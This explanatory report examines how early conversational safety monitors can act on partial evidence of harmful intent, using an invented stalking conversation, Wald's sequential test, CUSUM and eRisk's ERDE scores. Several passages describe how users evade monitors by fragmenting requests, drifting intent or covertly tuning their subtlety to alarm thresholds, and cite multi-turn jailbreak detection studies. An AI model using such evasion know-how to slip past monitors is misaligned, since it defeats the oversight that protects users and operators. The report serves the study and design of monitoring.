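# How Early Can Conversational Safety Monitors Act on Incomplete Evidence of Harmful Intent?

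## What a monitor decides after each message

A conversational safety monitor is a program that reads chats as they happen and checks for signs that someone may come to harm. The chats may be between two people on a game or social network, or between a person and an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. After each message, the monitor either acts or keeps reading. Acting early leaves more time to prevent harm, but it means acting on less text, and nearly all the people whose chats a monitor reads mean no harm and are in no danger.

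An invented conversation shows the difficulty. It has eight turns, each made up of a user's question and the AI assistant's answer. The user first asks which phone apps share a person's location with friends, then whether the sharing continues after two friends fall out, and then whether the phone's owner is notified when a friend looks up the location. Turn 4 is about the small tracking tags that people hang on their keys, and turn 5 is about how a person would notice a stranger's tag in a handbag. At turn 6 the user asks how much a photograph of a street reveals about where the street is. At turn 7 the user mentions a twenty-year-old woman who has moved to another town and stopped answering messages, and at turn 8 asks for step-by-step instructions for finding her new address without her knowing.

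These messages could all have come from a stalker, a novelist writing a thriller, or a worried parent whose daughter left home after a quarrel. After turn 2, the monitor has only two questions that any phone owner might ask, so an alert would be based on the topic alone. After turn 5, the questions share a theme, tracking people who may not know about it. But a woman who fears that someone is following her might also ask the fifth question, so the list of possible users has grown. After turn 8, the request is clear, but it is still unclear which of these users is making it. The monitor now has enough evidence to decide about the answer, because working instructions would help the stalker as well as the parent, while advice to ask the police for a welfare check would help the parent but not the stalker. It is much more doubtful whether the monitor has enough evidence to report the user to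 anyone.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, also start from the observation that the same innocent-looking turns can come from a harmless user or from an attacker who has spread a harmful aim across them. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, list several ways in which risk builds up over a conversation, including "fragmentation" and "intent drift". In fragmentation, the user has a forbidden goal from the start and splits it into questions that each look acceptable. In intent drift, the conversation begins as routine help and its goal shifts in small steps. Reading the early turns more closely may not help a monitor detect a stalker whose intent drifts, because the stalker may have no harmful intent at turn 2.

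### Counting alerts

The prefix is the part of the conversation that the monitor has seen so far, so after turn 5 of the example it is the first five turns. An alert is any decision by the monitor to act, such as by withholding an answer, showing a warning, passing the chat to a human reviewer, or reporting the user. The parent and the novelist are benign users, meaning that they have no harmful intent and are not at risk, and an alert on either of them is a false alarm. An alert on the stalker at turn 2 is a premature alert because, although the stalker does mean harm, the conversation does not yet contain enough evidence of it. A monitor that acts on that prefix will also act on the parent and the novelist.

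Now suppose a monitor reads 100,000 conversations, each from a different user, and 150 of them are harmful or come from someone at risk. These counts are also invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or at risk | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Benign | 998 | 98,852 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,118 | 98,882 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are truly harmful or at risk, here 150 in 100,000, or 0.15%. Recall is the share of those conversations that get an alert, here 120 of 150, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 120 of 1,118, or about 11%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low whenever either of them is low. Here it is 0.19. The monitor flags only 1 in 100 benign conversations, but there are so many of them that they account for almost nine in ten alerts.

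A base rate of 0.15% is plausible. OpenAI has estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to the IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* (2025). That estimate leaves out people at risk who show no explicit signs. In *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues (2012) counted 142 predators among the 97,671 users in a well-known collection of chat logs, which is also about 0.15%. That percentage reflects how the organisers assembled the collection, and it is higher when measured by conversation, since predators took part in about 3% of the conversations.

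Test data usually contain a far larger share of positive cases. eRisk is a yearly shared task, a public competition in which teams run their systems on the same hidden test data. Its 2025 edition had 102 users with depression and 807 without (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*). If the monitor in the table kept its recall and its 1% false alarm rate on that population, it would flag about 82 of the 102 and 8 of the 807. Its precision would be 91% and its F1 0.85. The monitor would be no better than before, so a precision figure means little without the base rate.

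None of these measures depends on when the monitor alerts. If a monitor flags the stalker at turn 2 on a guess, the table records a correct alert, just as it would at turn 8. Researchers therefore also report latency, the number of messages or turns the monitor reads before it alerts. They commonly compute it only over correct alerts; eRisk, for instance, takes the median. This excludes the cases the monitor misses, so a monitor that catches only the obvious cases can still have a low latency.

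Papers also use "latency" for computing time, which this report calls processing delay. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the word for both in *DeepContext*. They tested monitors on conversations in which users try to trick an assistant into breaking its rules. Their own monitor took an average of 4.24 turns to detect the attempt and 19 milliseconds of computing per turn. Llama-Prompt-Guard-2, a smaller program, needed only 4 milliseconds per turn but took an average of 5.83 turns. Qwen3Guard had the lowest latency in turns of the monitors they compared, at 3.12, but it caught just 36% of the attacks, and Albrethsen and colleagues suspect that these were mostly the blatant ones. A faster computer shortens the processing delay but doesn't give the monitor any more evidence at a given turn.

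### Three cases

Monitors face this choice in at least three settings, which differ in who is in danger and in what an alert can accomplish.

In grooming, an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse them sexually, so the target is the other person in the chat. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) describes how these chats often begin with exchanging personal details and building trust, when grooming is hard to detect. Later the adult tries to make sexual topics seem normal, isolate the child and arrange a meeting. The harm grows through the relationship and can be well advanced before anyone proposes to meet. Both kinds of error are grave, because a missed case may end in a sexual assault and a false alert may bring the police to an innocent person.

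In the self-harm case, the person at risk is the one writing, so "intent" means a state that calls for help rather than a matter for law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), staff reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others and could refer imminent threats to the police, but the company was not then referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a gentler response, in which ChatGPT declines to give instructions for self-harm and shows local crisis services. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it is a small mistake, so an early alert is easier to defend here than in the grooming case, as long as it only offers help.

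The third case is a user who gathers help from an AI assistant to harm others. Here the monitor can check the assistant's answer before the user sees it. In the set-up of Shen and colleagues, the monitor receives the earlier turns, the new question and the undelivered answer, then passes or blocks the answer. It looks for the harm-enabling turn, the first turn at which delivering the answer would give the user enough to do harm. In the invented conversation, that is turn 8 if the assistant has drafted a working method for finding the woman. If the draft only recommends a welfare check, the conversation has no harm-enabling turn, even though the user's questions are the same. Waiting is less risky for this monitor than for a monitor of grooming chats, because the user has to get part of what they need from the assistant. This advantage shrinks if the user already has the missing knowledge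 or collects it in several separate conversations.

Each setting has its own hard negatives, which are benign conversations that researchers choose because they look like harmful ones. A monitor that has learned only the topic will misclassify them. For grooming, Vogt and colleagues included sexual chats between consenting adults. Shen and colleagues generated harmless technical conversations that share the vocabulary of the harmful ones. For depression, Losada and Crestani's *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use* (2016) includes people who wrote in a depression forum without having depression themselves, most of them because a close relative had it.

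Researchers in this field were late to consider timing. PAN's shared task *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* gave teams chat logs and asked them to identify the predators and the most telling lines. This forensic work is useful for prosecution, but the scoring did not account for how early in a chat the evidence appeared. In 2016, Losada and Crestani complained that existing technology was "only reactive" and proposed a task in which a system reads a person's writings in order and must also choose when to decide. eRisk grew out of that proposal in 2017, and Vogt and colleagues applied the idea to grooming in 2021. Researchers have since taken up the same problem in work on AI assistants, and eRisk has also moved in that direction. The CLEF eRisk *Call for Participation* for 2026, its tenth edition, includes a task on detecting depression in conversation with language models.

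### Why an alert weighs more than silence

An alert commits a monitor more than waiting does. Under the eRisk rules, an alert about a user is final, but a team that has stayed silent can still raise one after the next batch of text. Vogt and colleagues define the task with the same imbalance. Their monitor classifies every prefix of a chat and stops at the first warning, but it never declares a running chat harmless, because later messages could still reveal harm. A monitor that could clear a chat and stop reading would also be easy to evade, since an offender would only have to open with a long stretch of small talk.

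The imbalance hurts benign users, because the monitor can falsely flag them at any message. Suppose each message has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off a false alarm. Over 1,000 messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Assuming independence overstates this risk, because each prefix shares almost all its text with the next. Still, a small error rate per message can become a large one per conversation, and the complete grooming chats that Vogt and colleagues used averaged about 2,000 messages.

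Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, describe a more basic problem. They call it the prefix problem, in which the pattern a system is looking for may begin exactly as a longer, innocent pattern does. They write about streams of measurements but use words as an example. A system that listens for "cat" and reacts to the opening sound will also react to "cattle" and "catalog". They argue that retracting the alarm after hearing the rest doesn't help, because an early alarm is meant to set off an action, and by then the action has happened. If the system instead waits until it is sure it won't have to retract the alarm, the alarm is no longer early.

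Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues published a reply, *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* (2021), and in *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) they worked out what changes when a system can revise its decision but is penalised for doing so. They contrast the Normandy landings of June 1944, which nobody could call back once Eisenhower had launched them, with a self-driving car that can brake and then change course. The car may detect a dark shape 300 metres ahead, brake although the chance of a real obstacle is only 0.008, and release the brake when its radar comes into range and finds nothing. Braking on such thin evidence is sensible because a collision would be far worse than a few seconds of lost speed.

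For a conversational monitor, how much Wu, Der and Keogh's objection matters depends on what the alert does. Some alerts resemble the brake. The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) can probe the user's intent, reshape the assistant's answer or, at most, refuse outright. In the invented conversation, it could ask at turn 7 who the young woman is, although a stalker can lie. A block is firmer, but Shen and colleagues note that the conversation could continue after one, although they stop there in their experiments. OpenAI bans accounts for violence and lets people appeal, according to *Our commitment to community safety*, so a mistaken ban can be reversed, although the user loses access in the meantime. The company also refers some cases to the police, and an appeal cannot undo a police visit.

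## What statistical theory says about waiting for more evidence

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the choice between deciding now and waiting for more evidence. He worked out when a factory inspector has tested enough items to accept or reject a batch. Researchers still use his method, the sequential probability ratio test, as the standard for judging rules for stopping early.

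### Adding up evidence

The test compares two hypotheses, that a conversation is harmful and that it is benign. For each new turn, the monitor calculates a likelihood ratio by dividing the probability of that turn in a harmful conversation by its probability in a benign one. A question that is three times as common in harmful conversations as in benign ones has a ratio of 3.

Ratios multiply from turn to turn, so it is convenient to add their natural logarithms instead. The sum is measured in nats. A ratio of 3 adds 1.10 nats, and a ratio of 1 adds nothing. A ratio below 1 means the turn is more typical of benign users, so it lowers the sum.

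*Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Srivastava, Plarre and Bullo, 2009) sets out the procedure in three steps. The monitor computes the log-likelihood ratio of the newest turn, adds it to the running total, and compares the total with two bounds. It classifies the conversation as harmful if the total is above the upper bound and as benign if the total is below the lower bound. If the total is between the bounds, the monitor reads another turn.

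The bounds follow from the error rates that the operator will tolerate. Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the share of harmful conversations that the monitor misses, which is one minus recall. Wald's formulas are:

- upper bound = ln((1 − β) ÷ α)
- lower bound = ln(β ÷ (1 − α))

For a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the upper bound is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.01) = ln 90 = 4.50 nats, and the lower bound is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.99) = −2.29 nats. The table applies these bounds to the invented conversation about tracking a young woman, using invented ratios.

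| Turn | Subject of the question | Ratio | Nats added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Location-sharing apps | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Sharing after a quarrel | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Whether the owner is notified | 2 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 4 | Tracking tags | 1 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| 5 | Noticing a stranger's tag | 0.67 | −0.41 | 0.69 |
| 6 | Locating a street from a photograph | 2 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
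| 7 | A woman who stopped answering | 5 | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| 8 | Finding her address secretly | 10 | 2.30 | 5.30 |

Turn 5 lowers the total because people who fear that someone is following them ask the same thing. The monitor alerts at turn 8. If the operator tolerated a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, the upper bound would be ln 900 = 6.80, and the monitor would still not have reached a decision after the user asked for the address.

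### How many turns the test needs

The average wait depends on how much evidence a turn carries. Suppose that turns in harmful chats add 0.5 nats on average, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.65. When the test stops, the total is near the upper bound in the 90% of harmful chats that it catches, and near the lower bound in the 10% that it wrongly clears. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the average total at that point is

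0.9 × 4.50 + 0.1 × (−2.29) = 3.82 nats,

and 3.82 ÷ 0.5 = 7.6, or about 8 turns. At a rate of 0.1%, the bounds are 6.80 and −2.30, so the average is 0.9 × 6.80 − 0.1 × 2.30 = 5.89 nats, and 5.89 ÷ 0.5 = 11.8, or about 12 turns.

Waiting four extra turns therefore cuts false alarms by a factor of ten. The benefit depends on the base rate. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations include 99,900 benign ones and 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor catches 90.

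| False-alarm rate | Average turns in harmful chats | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6 | 90 | 999 | 90 ÷ 1,089 = 8% |
| 0.1% | 11.8 | 90 | 100 | 90 ÷ 190 = 47% |
| 0.01% | 15.9 | 90 | 10 | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |

Working with odds gives the same result. Before the first turn, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 999. A ratio of 90 raises them to 90 to 999, a probability of 8%, and a ratio of 900 raises them to 900 to 999, or 47%. The ratios in the invented conversation multiply to 200, so even after turn 8 the chance that the user means harm is only about one in six.

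Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that any test using the same information, with error rates at least as low, needs at least as many observations on average as this one, in both benign and harmful cases. Wald also proved a lower bound on the average evidence needed, which *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates. In this example, the bound is the same 3.82 nats. If each turn carries only 0.5 nats, a better language model cannot get below this bound. To decide sooner, the monitor would need more information, such as the account's history.

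A test that stops once the evidence is strong enough can need far fewer observations on average than a test of fixed length. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) compares the two using a coin that either is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. The fixed-length test needs 280 tosses, while Wald's sequential test needs an average of about 138 if the coin is fair and 139 if it lands heads 60% of the time. But if the coin lands heads 55% of the time, so neither hypothesis is true, the average rises to about 235. A conversation that fits neither the harmful nor the benign model could likewise keep a monitor undecided for much longer than calculations based on those models predict.

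Wald's formulas are approximate because a single piece of evidence can push the total past a bound instead of exactly to it. In the invented conversation, turn 8 raises the total from 3.00 to 5.30, past the bound of 4.50. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that the formulas therefore guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, so either rate alone may exceed its target. Bounds of ln(1 ÷ α) and ln β guarantee that both rates stay within their targets, and here they would raise the upper bound only from 4.50 to 4.61.

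### Conversations that turn harmful midway

Wald's test assumes that a conversation is harmful or benign throughout. Under that assumption, benign turns are evidence about the turns still to come, and a monitor can safely stop reading at the lower bound. If benign turns subtract 0.5 nats on average, the monitor would clear a typical benign chat after four or five turns. It would then miss a user who begins with ordinary questions and forms a harmful plan at turn 20.

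One remedy is to drop the lower bound, so that the monitor never clears anyone. Fischer and Ramdas show that a monitor which alerts when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α will falsely flag at most a share α of benign conversations, however long they run. This works because benign turns keep lowering the ratio, which makes a false alarm less and less likely. With a fixed error rate per message, the chance of a false alarm would grow with each message.

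But that is a drawback when a conversation changes. After 50 benign turns, the total is about −25 nats. If the user becomes harmful at turn 51, the monitor needs 25 + 4.61 = 29.61 nats to reach the upper bound, which takes about 59 turns at 0.5 nats each.

Quickest change detection deals with this case. Its best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule:

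new total = max(0, old total + log-likelihood ratio of the newest turn)

The CUSUM total can never fall below zero, so a long innocent opening does not offset later evidence of harmful intent. With an upper bound of 4.61, the monitor would alert about 9 turns after the change instead of 59. In effect, CUSUM repeats Wald's test with the lower bound at zero. Reaching that bound means only that the monitor has no evidence of a change so far, so it restarts the test at the next turn and never permanently clears the chat.

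This flexibility weakens the guarantee on false alarms. A CUSUM monitor that reads a benign conversation for long enough will eventually raise one, so the theory limits how often this happens. The usual measure is the average run length, the average number of benign turns before a false alarm. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay after a change is roughly

ln(average run length) ÷ average nats per harmful turn.

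*Beyond boundaries* (2024), on the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, explains that no method has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. Lorden therefore looked for the method with the shortest worst-case delay, and CUSUM comes close to it. Xie and colleagues show the tradeoff between delay and false alarms in a single simulation run. They slightly shifted the average of a noisy signal after 500 observations. With an alarm threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted to the shift sooner, but it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

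Limiting the chance of a false alarm per chat delays detection more when chats are long. The average grooming chat in the data of Vogt and colleagues has 2,000 messages. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a benign chat of that length to 1%, a monitor needs an average run length of about 200,000 messages between false alarms. If each harmful message carries 0.5 nats, the delay is then ln 200,000 ÷ 0.5, or about 24 messages after the change. A monitor that averages one false alarm per 1,000 messages needs only about 14, but it would raise around two false alarms, on average, in a benign chat of 2,000 messages.

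### Putting a price on delay

Wald's test and CUSUM fix the error rates and then minimise the wait. Early classification of time series is the task of labelling a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat recording, before it ends. Instead of fixing error rates, research on this task scores each decision by adding a penalty for any misclassification to a penalty that grows with delay.

Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of error now and expects a 12% chance in two turns, and that an error carries a loss of 100 units. Deciding now has an expected loss of 20. If each turn of delay adds 3 units, waiting has an expected loss of 12 + 6 = 18, so the monitor should read on. At 5 units per turn, the total rises to 12 + 10 = 22, and the monitor should decide now. Achenchabe and colleagues describe a system that, at every step, compares deciding now with waiting until each of the remaining steps,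 using the past behaviour of similar series to predict the errors. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, compared nine methods for balancing accuracy against delay.

Wu and colleagues argue that such an approach must at least break even. In their example, cleaning a chemical plant after a foaming accident costs $1,000 and responding to a warning costs $200, so warnings pay for themselves only if at least one in five is correct. At those prices, the monitor with 8% precision would lose money and the one with 47% would save it. The harm from a false accusation or a missed assault is much harder to quantify, but it sets the threshold in the same way.

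### Shared openings

The cost calculation assumes that the system can estimate its future errors. Wu and colleagues question this assumption because innocent and harmful sequences can begin the same way. They also describe two related problems. In the inclusion problem, the target is made of parts that are common on their own, such as "light" and "weight" in "lightweight". In the homophone problem, two different events produce the same measurements, just as "flour" and "flower" sound the same.

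All three have counterparts in chats. Most people who ask about phone location, for example, have no larger plan. The homophone problem is the hardest, because a novelist may ask for everything that a stalker asks for, in the same order. A monitor can tell the two apart by reading further only if their conversations eventually differ.

Wu and colleagues tested a published early classifier on recordings of actors drawing a gun or pointing a finger, which they placed between long stretches of random movement. The classifier raised thousands of false alarms for every correct one. They also found that most of the recordings end with one or two seconds in which the actor's hand is at rest, so a classifier could look early just by deciding before that ending. Similarly, an alert halfway through a chat can look early but is late if the harm occurred in the first third.

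Achenchabe and colleagues reply that a classifier trained on ambiguous openings learns to wait. If "cat" is often the beginning of "catalog" in the training data, the classifier won't decide after seeing only "cat". They also argue that it is often right to act before being certain, since an animal that flees only when the predator is in full view has waited too long.

While harmful and innocent conversations share the same opening, each turn's likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the running total of log-likelihood ratios barely changes and Wald's test keeps waiting without a special rule. If the first six turns carry no evidence and later ones carry 0.5 nats each, the average alert in a harmful chat moves from about turn 8 to about turn 14. The reply therefore answers the charge that early classifiers must produce too many false alarms, provided that their training data contain innocent continuations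 in realistic numbers. But the alert comes later, and if the harm comes at turn 10, this monitor will usually be too late. The length of the shared opening has to be measured, and the ambiguity can end early. Wu and colleagues note that anyone who has typed "albuquer" almost certainly means the city in New Mexico.

*ParetoMIL* is a system that learns when to stop reading a dialogue. Its abstract makes a different criticism, that early classification neglects the complex relationship between events in single turns and the risk of the whole dialogue.

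### Turns are not independent

That complaint also applies to the arithmetic, because the worked example treats each turn as a separate piece of evidence. When a user splits a harmful request into parts, as Mishra and colleagues describe, every turn may score below the alert threshold. A question about tracking tags, for example, may be harmless alone but suspicious after a remark about a woman who has cut off contact. A monitor that scores each turn alone can just as easily overstate the evidence, because it will count a suspicious question twice if the user rephrases it after an unclear answer.

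In principle, the monitor can correct for this simply by computing how probable each turn is given everything before it, under each explanation. The logarithms then still add up correctly, and the limit on false alarms that Fischer and Ramdas describe still holds, since it doesn't require the turns to be independent. The predicted waiting time is less reliable because it assumes a steady average of 0.5 nats per turn, whereas a real conversation may provide almost no evidence for thirty turns and then a great deal in one.

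### The likelihoods are unknown

Nobody knows how probable a given message is among all harmful conversations, so practical monitors use a trained classifier's score instead. *SafeDream* (2026) does this to detect attempts to trick an AI assistant over several turns. Its monitor converts each risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations, and feeds the result into CUSUM. Not all of CUSUM's guarantees carry over, because a true log-likelihood ratio is negative on average in benign conversations, while a score measured from the benign average is zero on average. The running total therefore has no tendency to fall, and random fluctuations can push it to the upper bound much sooner than the theory predicts.

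Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, avoids this by subtracting a value halfway between the benign and harmful averages. The paper studies a related task, detecting when a language model begins to make things up, and also measures how much evidence a learned score loses. Itkin estimated from the available features that an ideal detector would need about 1.3 tokens (words or parts of words) after that point, at one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were under a third of the total, and 56 to 66 tokens when missed cases were included. The learned score used only 1/4.5 of the evidence in the features. A similar loss in a chat monitor would stretch a 9-turn delay to about 41 turns.

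An operator can still control false alarms without knowing the likelihoods. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, take any classifier's safety score and raise an alarm when it first falls below a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of labelled conversations. If R is the share of the n safe conversations in the sample that would trigger a false alarm, the simpler of their two methods picks the most sensitive threshold for which

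n ÷ (n + 1) × R + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the tolerated false-alarm rate.

When the formula is applied to a sample of safe conversations, the false-alarm rate on new conversations stays within the limit on average over possible samples. The limit covers the whole conversation, so the chance of a false alarm does not build up with each message as it would under a per-message limit. Even with no false alarms in the sample, the formula requires at least 99 safe conversations for a limit of 1% and 999 for a limit of 0.1%. New conversations must also resemble the sample, and they may stop doing so once users learn what triggers an alert.

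The formula does not guarantee any level of recall. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored conversations in which testers had tried to make a model misbehave, false alarms stayed within the limit, but the monitors detected fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. They attribute this to the classifier, Llama Guard, which had not been trained for this task. One of the more elaborate monitors, which accumulated evidence for a sequential test, detected more unsafe conversations than the single threshold did, but later.

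Benign users also differ from one another, which a single benign model hides. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that when innocent behavior can follow many patterns, the minimum wait depends on the one closest to the harmful pattern. Suppose each of a stalker's turns provides 0.5 nats of evidence distinguishing the stalker from the average user, but only 0.05 nats distinguishing the stalker from a thriller writer. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% for thriller writers too would take about 4.61 ÷ 0.05 = 92 turns. An operator can avoid that wait by limiting the false-alarm rate to 1% only on average over all users, but then the false alarms will fall mostly on people whose innocent conversations look most like harmful ones.

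### A hostile user controls the evidence

Wald's sequential test was designed for factory inspection, where faulty items do not try to avoid detection. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary that can choose a new behaviour from a given set at every step, after seeing everything so far. The paper shows that the closest pair of harmful and benign behaviours determines how fast errors can shrink. Its results require that the sets of harmful and benign behaviours do not overlap. If a stalker can get everything they need while writing exactly as a novelist would, each turn provides no evidence and waiting does not help.

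*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) considers an attacker who knows how rarely the monitor may raise a false alarm and adjusts the subtlety of the harmful behaviour to match. Suppose the operator raises the average run length, which is the mean number of turns before a false alarm, from 1,000 to 1,000,000. For an ordinary offender whose turns each provide 0.5 nats of evidence, the detection delay only doubles, from about 14 turns to 28. For the covert attacker, the delay grows in proportion to the run length, so it becomes about a thousand times as long.

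However, a subtler attacker also does less damage at each step. Ramtin and colleagues measure total damage as the delay multiplied by a quantity that shrinks as the attacker's behaviour comes closer to normal. A groomer may be able to accept this, since weeks of friendly talk also build the child's trust. A user who wants dangerous instructions from an AI assistant has less room to be subtle, because at some point the answer has to contain them. People at risk of self-harm may hide their state, but they rarely plan their messages around a detector.

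### What theory can bound

Statistical theory can set a minimum average wait for given error rates and a given amount of evidence per turn. It can also cap false alarms if the operator has a sound model or a representative sample of benign conversations. However, the operator cannot derive the amount of evidence per turn from theory alone, and there is no theoretical guarantee that enough evidence will arrive before the harm does.

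The minimum shows how informative each turn must be for a very early alert. After three turns at 0.5 nats each, a typical harmful conversation has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a conversation with that ratio still has less than a 0.5% chance of being harmful. To reach 47% precision and 90% recall by turn 3 on average, each turn would have to provide about 2 nats, making a typical turn about seven times as likely in a harmful conversation as in a benign one. Questions about location-sharing apps are unlikely to provide nearly that much evidence.

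## Scores that penalise late alerts

Statistical theory gives a minimum wait, but it doesn't show which of two working monitors is better. To compare them, researchers run both on the same recorded data and use a score that gets worse when a correct alert comes late. The eRisk competitions use two such scores. Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE) measures error, so lower is better. Latency-weighted F1 is F1 with a deduction for delay, so higher is better. Both come from research on depression among Reddit users. In that research, a message is a post or a comment, and the label "depressed" or "not depressed" applies to the whole person.

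### Early Risk Detection Error

Losada and Crestani defined ERDE in the 2016 paper that led to eRisk. Each user in the test data adds a cost, and the score is the average cost over all users. With the settings that eRisk adopted, the costs are:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Benign user, no alert | 0 |
| Benign user, alert (false alarm) | a fixed price below 1 |
| At-risk user, no alert (miss) | 1 |
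| At-risk user, alert after k messages | the lateness cost |

The lateness cost is

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o)),

where o is the message at which the cost reaches 0.5. eRisk reports the score for o = 5 and o = 50, under the names ERDE5 and ERDE50.

| Alert after message | Lateness cost, ERDE5 | Lateness cost, ERDE50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
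| 45 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 55 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Both penalty curves are almost step functions. Under ERDE50, an alert after 40 messages receives practically no penalty, while an alert after 60 scores no better than a miss. Losada, Crestani and Parapar (2017), in *eRISK 2017*, call ERDE5 "extremely stringent" and say it favours systems that raise few but quick alerts. They penalise a very late alert as much as a miss because late detection can have severe consequences.

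The timing of a monitor's decision about a benign user doesn't affect its score. Losada and Crestani reason that these users need no early intervention, so a monitor only has to distinguish them from people at risk. A false alarm therefore receives the same penalty after one message as after 500.

### The price of a false alarm

So few people are at risk that a monitor could score well by never alerting if false alarms and misses carried the same penalty. To prevent this, Losada and Crestani suggested setting the penalty for a false alarm according to the base rate. If 1% of the users in the data are at risk, the penalty is 0.01 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss.

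In the 2025 eRisk data, 102 of 909 users were depressed, so the penalty for each false alarm is the base rate, 102 ÷ 909 = 0.112. A monitor that alerts on everyone after the first message raises 807 false alarms, which add 807 × 0.112 = 90.6 in penalties. Its 102 correct alerts add 0.018 each under ERDE5, or 1.8 together, so its average penalty is 92.4 ÷ 909 = 0.102. A monitor that never alerts gets a penalty of 1 for each of its 102 misses and scores worse, at 0.112.

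| Strategy | ERDE5 | ERDE50 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on all 909 users after message 1 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| Never alert | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0 |
| Alert on exactly the 102 at-risk users after message 8 | 0.107 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

The two useless strategies get almost the same score. On ERDE5, the monitor that makes no mistakes but takes eight messages to decide scores worse than the one that flags everybody.

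The near-tie follows from the rule for setting penalties and would appear at any low base rate. In the invented example of 100,000 conversations, 150 of them harmful or at risk, each false alarm would carry a penalty of 0.0015. Flagging all 99,850 benign conversations would then add up to a penalty of 149.8, against 150 for missing every true case. Treating these outcomes as almost equally bad may be defensible if an alert only displays a helpline number, but hardly if it sends the police. Losada and colleagues say that a mental health agency could set the penalties to suit the consequences of late detection.

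The organisers' setting for 2017 matches the rule. They fixed the penalty for a false alarm at 0.1296, which *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) traces to the 52 depressed users among 401 in the test data. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (Bucur and Dinu, 2020) gives the same penalty for the 2018 data, although only 79 of 820 test users, or 9.6%, were depressed. With that penalty, never alerting gets a lower, and therefore better, ERDE50 score on the 2018 data (0.096) than flagging everyone (about 0.117).

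For 2025, Parapar and colleagues do not state the penalty for a false alarm, but their results suggest that the organisers used the base rate of the new data. One entry, from Capy-team, flagged nearly everyone, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.11. It scored 0.11 on ERDE5 and 0.10 on ERDE50, whereas the old penalty of 0.1296 would have put its ERDE50 at 0.11 or higher. Another entry, from COTECMAR-UTB, caught only about 1% of the depressed users but scored 0.11 on both measures, so the ERDE scores barely distinguish the two systems.

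Burdisso and colleagues found the same effect when they compared several text classifiers that read the 2017 data one message at a time. A simple word-counting method had the best ERDE5, 10.6%, but it flagged almost everyone, with a precision of 0.14 and an F1 of 0.24. Their own method had an F1 of 0.54 but an ERDE5 of 11.0%. The order reversed on ERDE50, with 7.2% for their method and 10.4% for the word-counting one, because the longer deadline gave the better classifier more time.

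### Chunks and percentages

In its first two years, eRisk released each person's history in ten chunks, and a system had to read a whole chunk before it could alert. Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018), in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*, calculated how this affected scores. The depressed users in the 2017 test data averaged 360 messages each, so a typical first chunk ran far past the fifth message. A system that identified every user correctly after one chunk would still have had an ERDE5 of 10.60%. If it had waited for all ten chunks, it would have scored 12.97%, the same as a system that never alerted.

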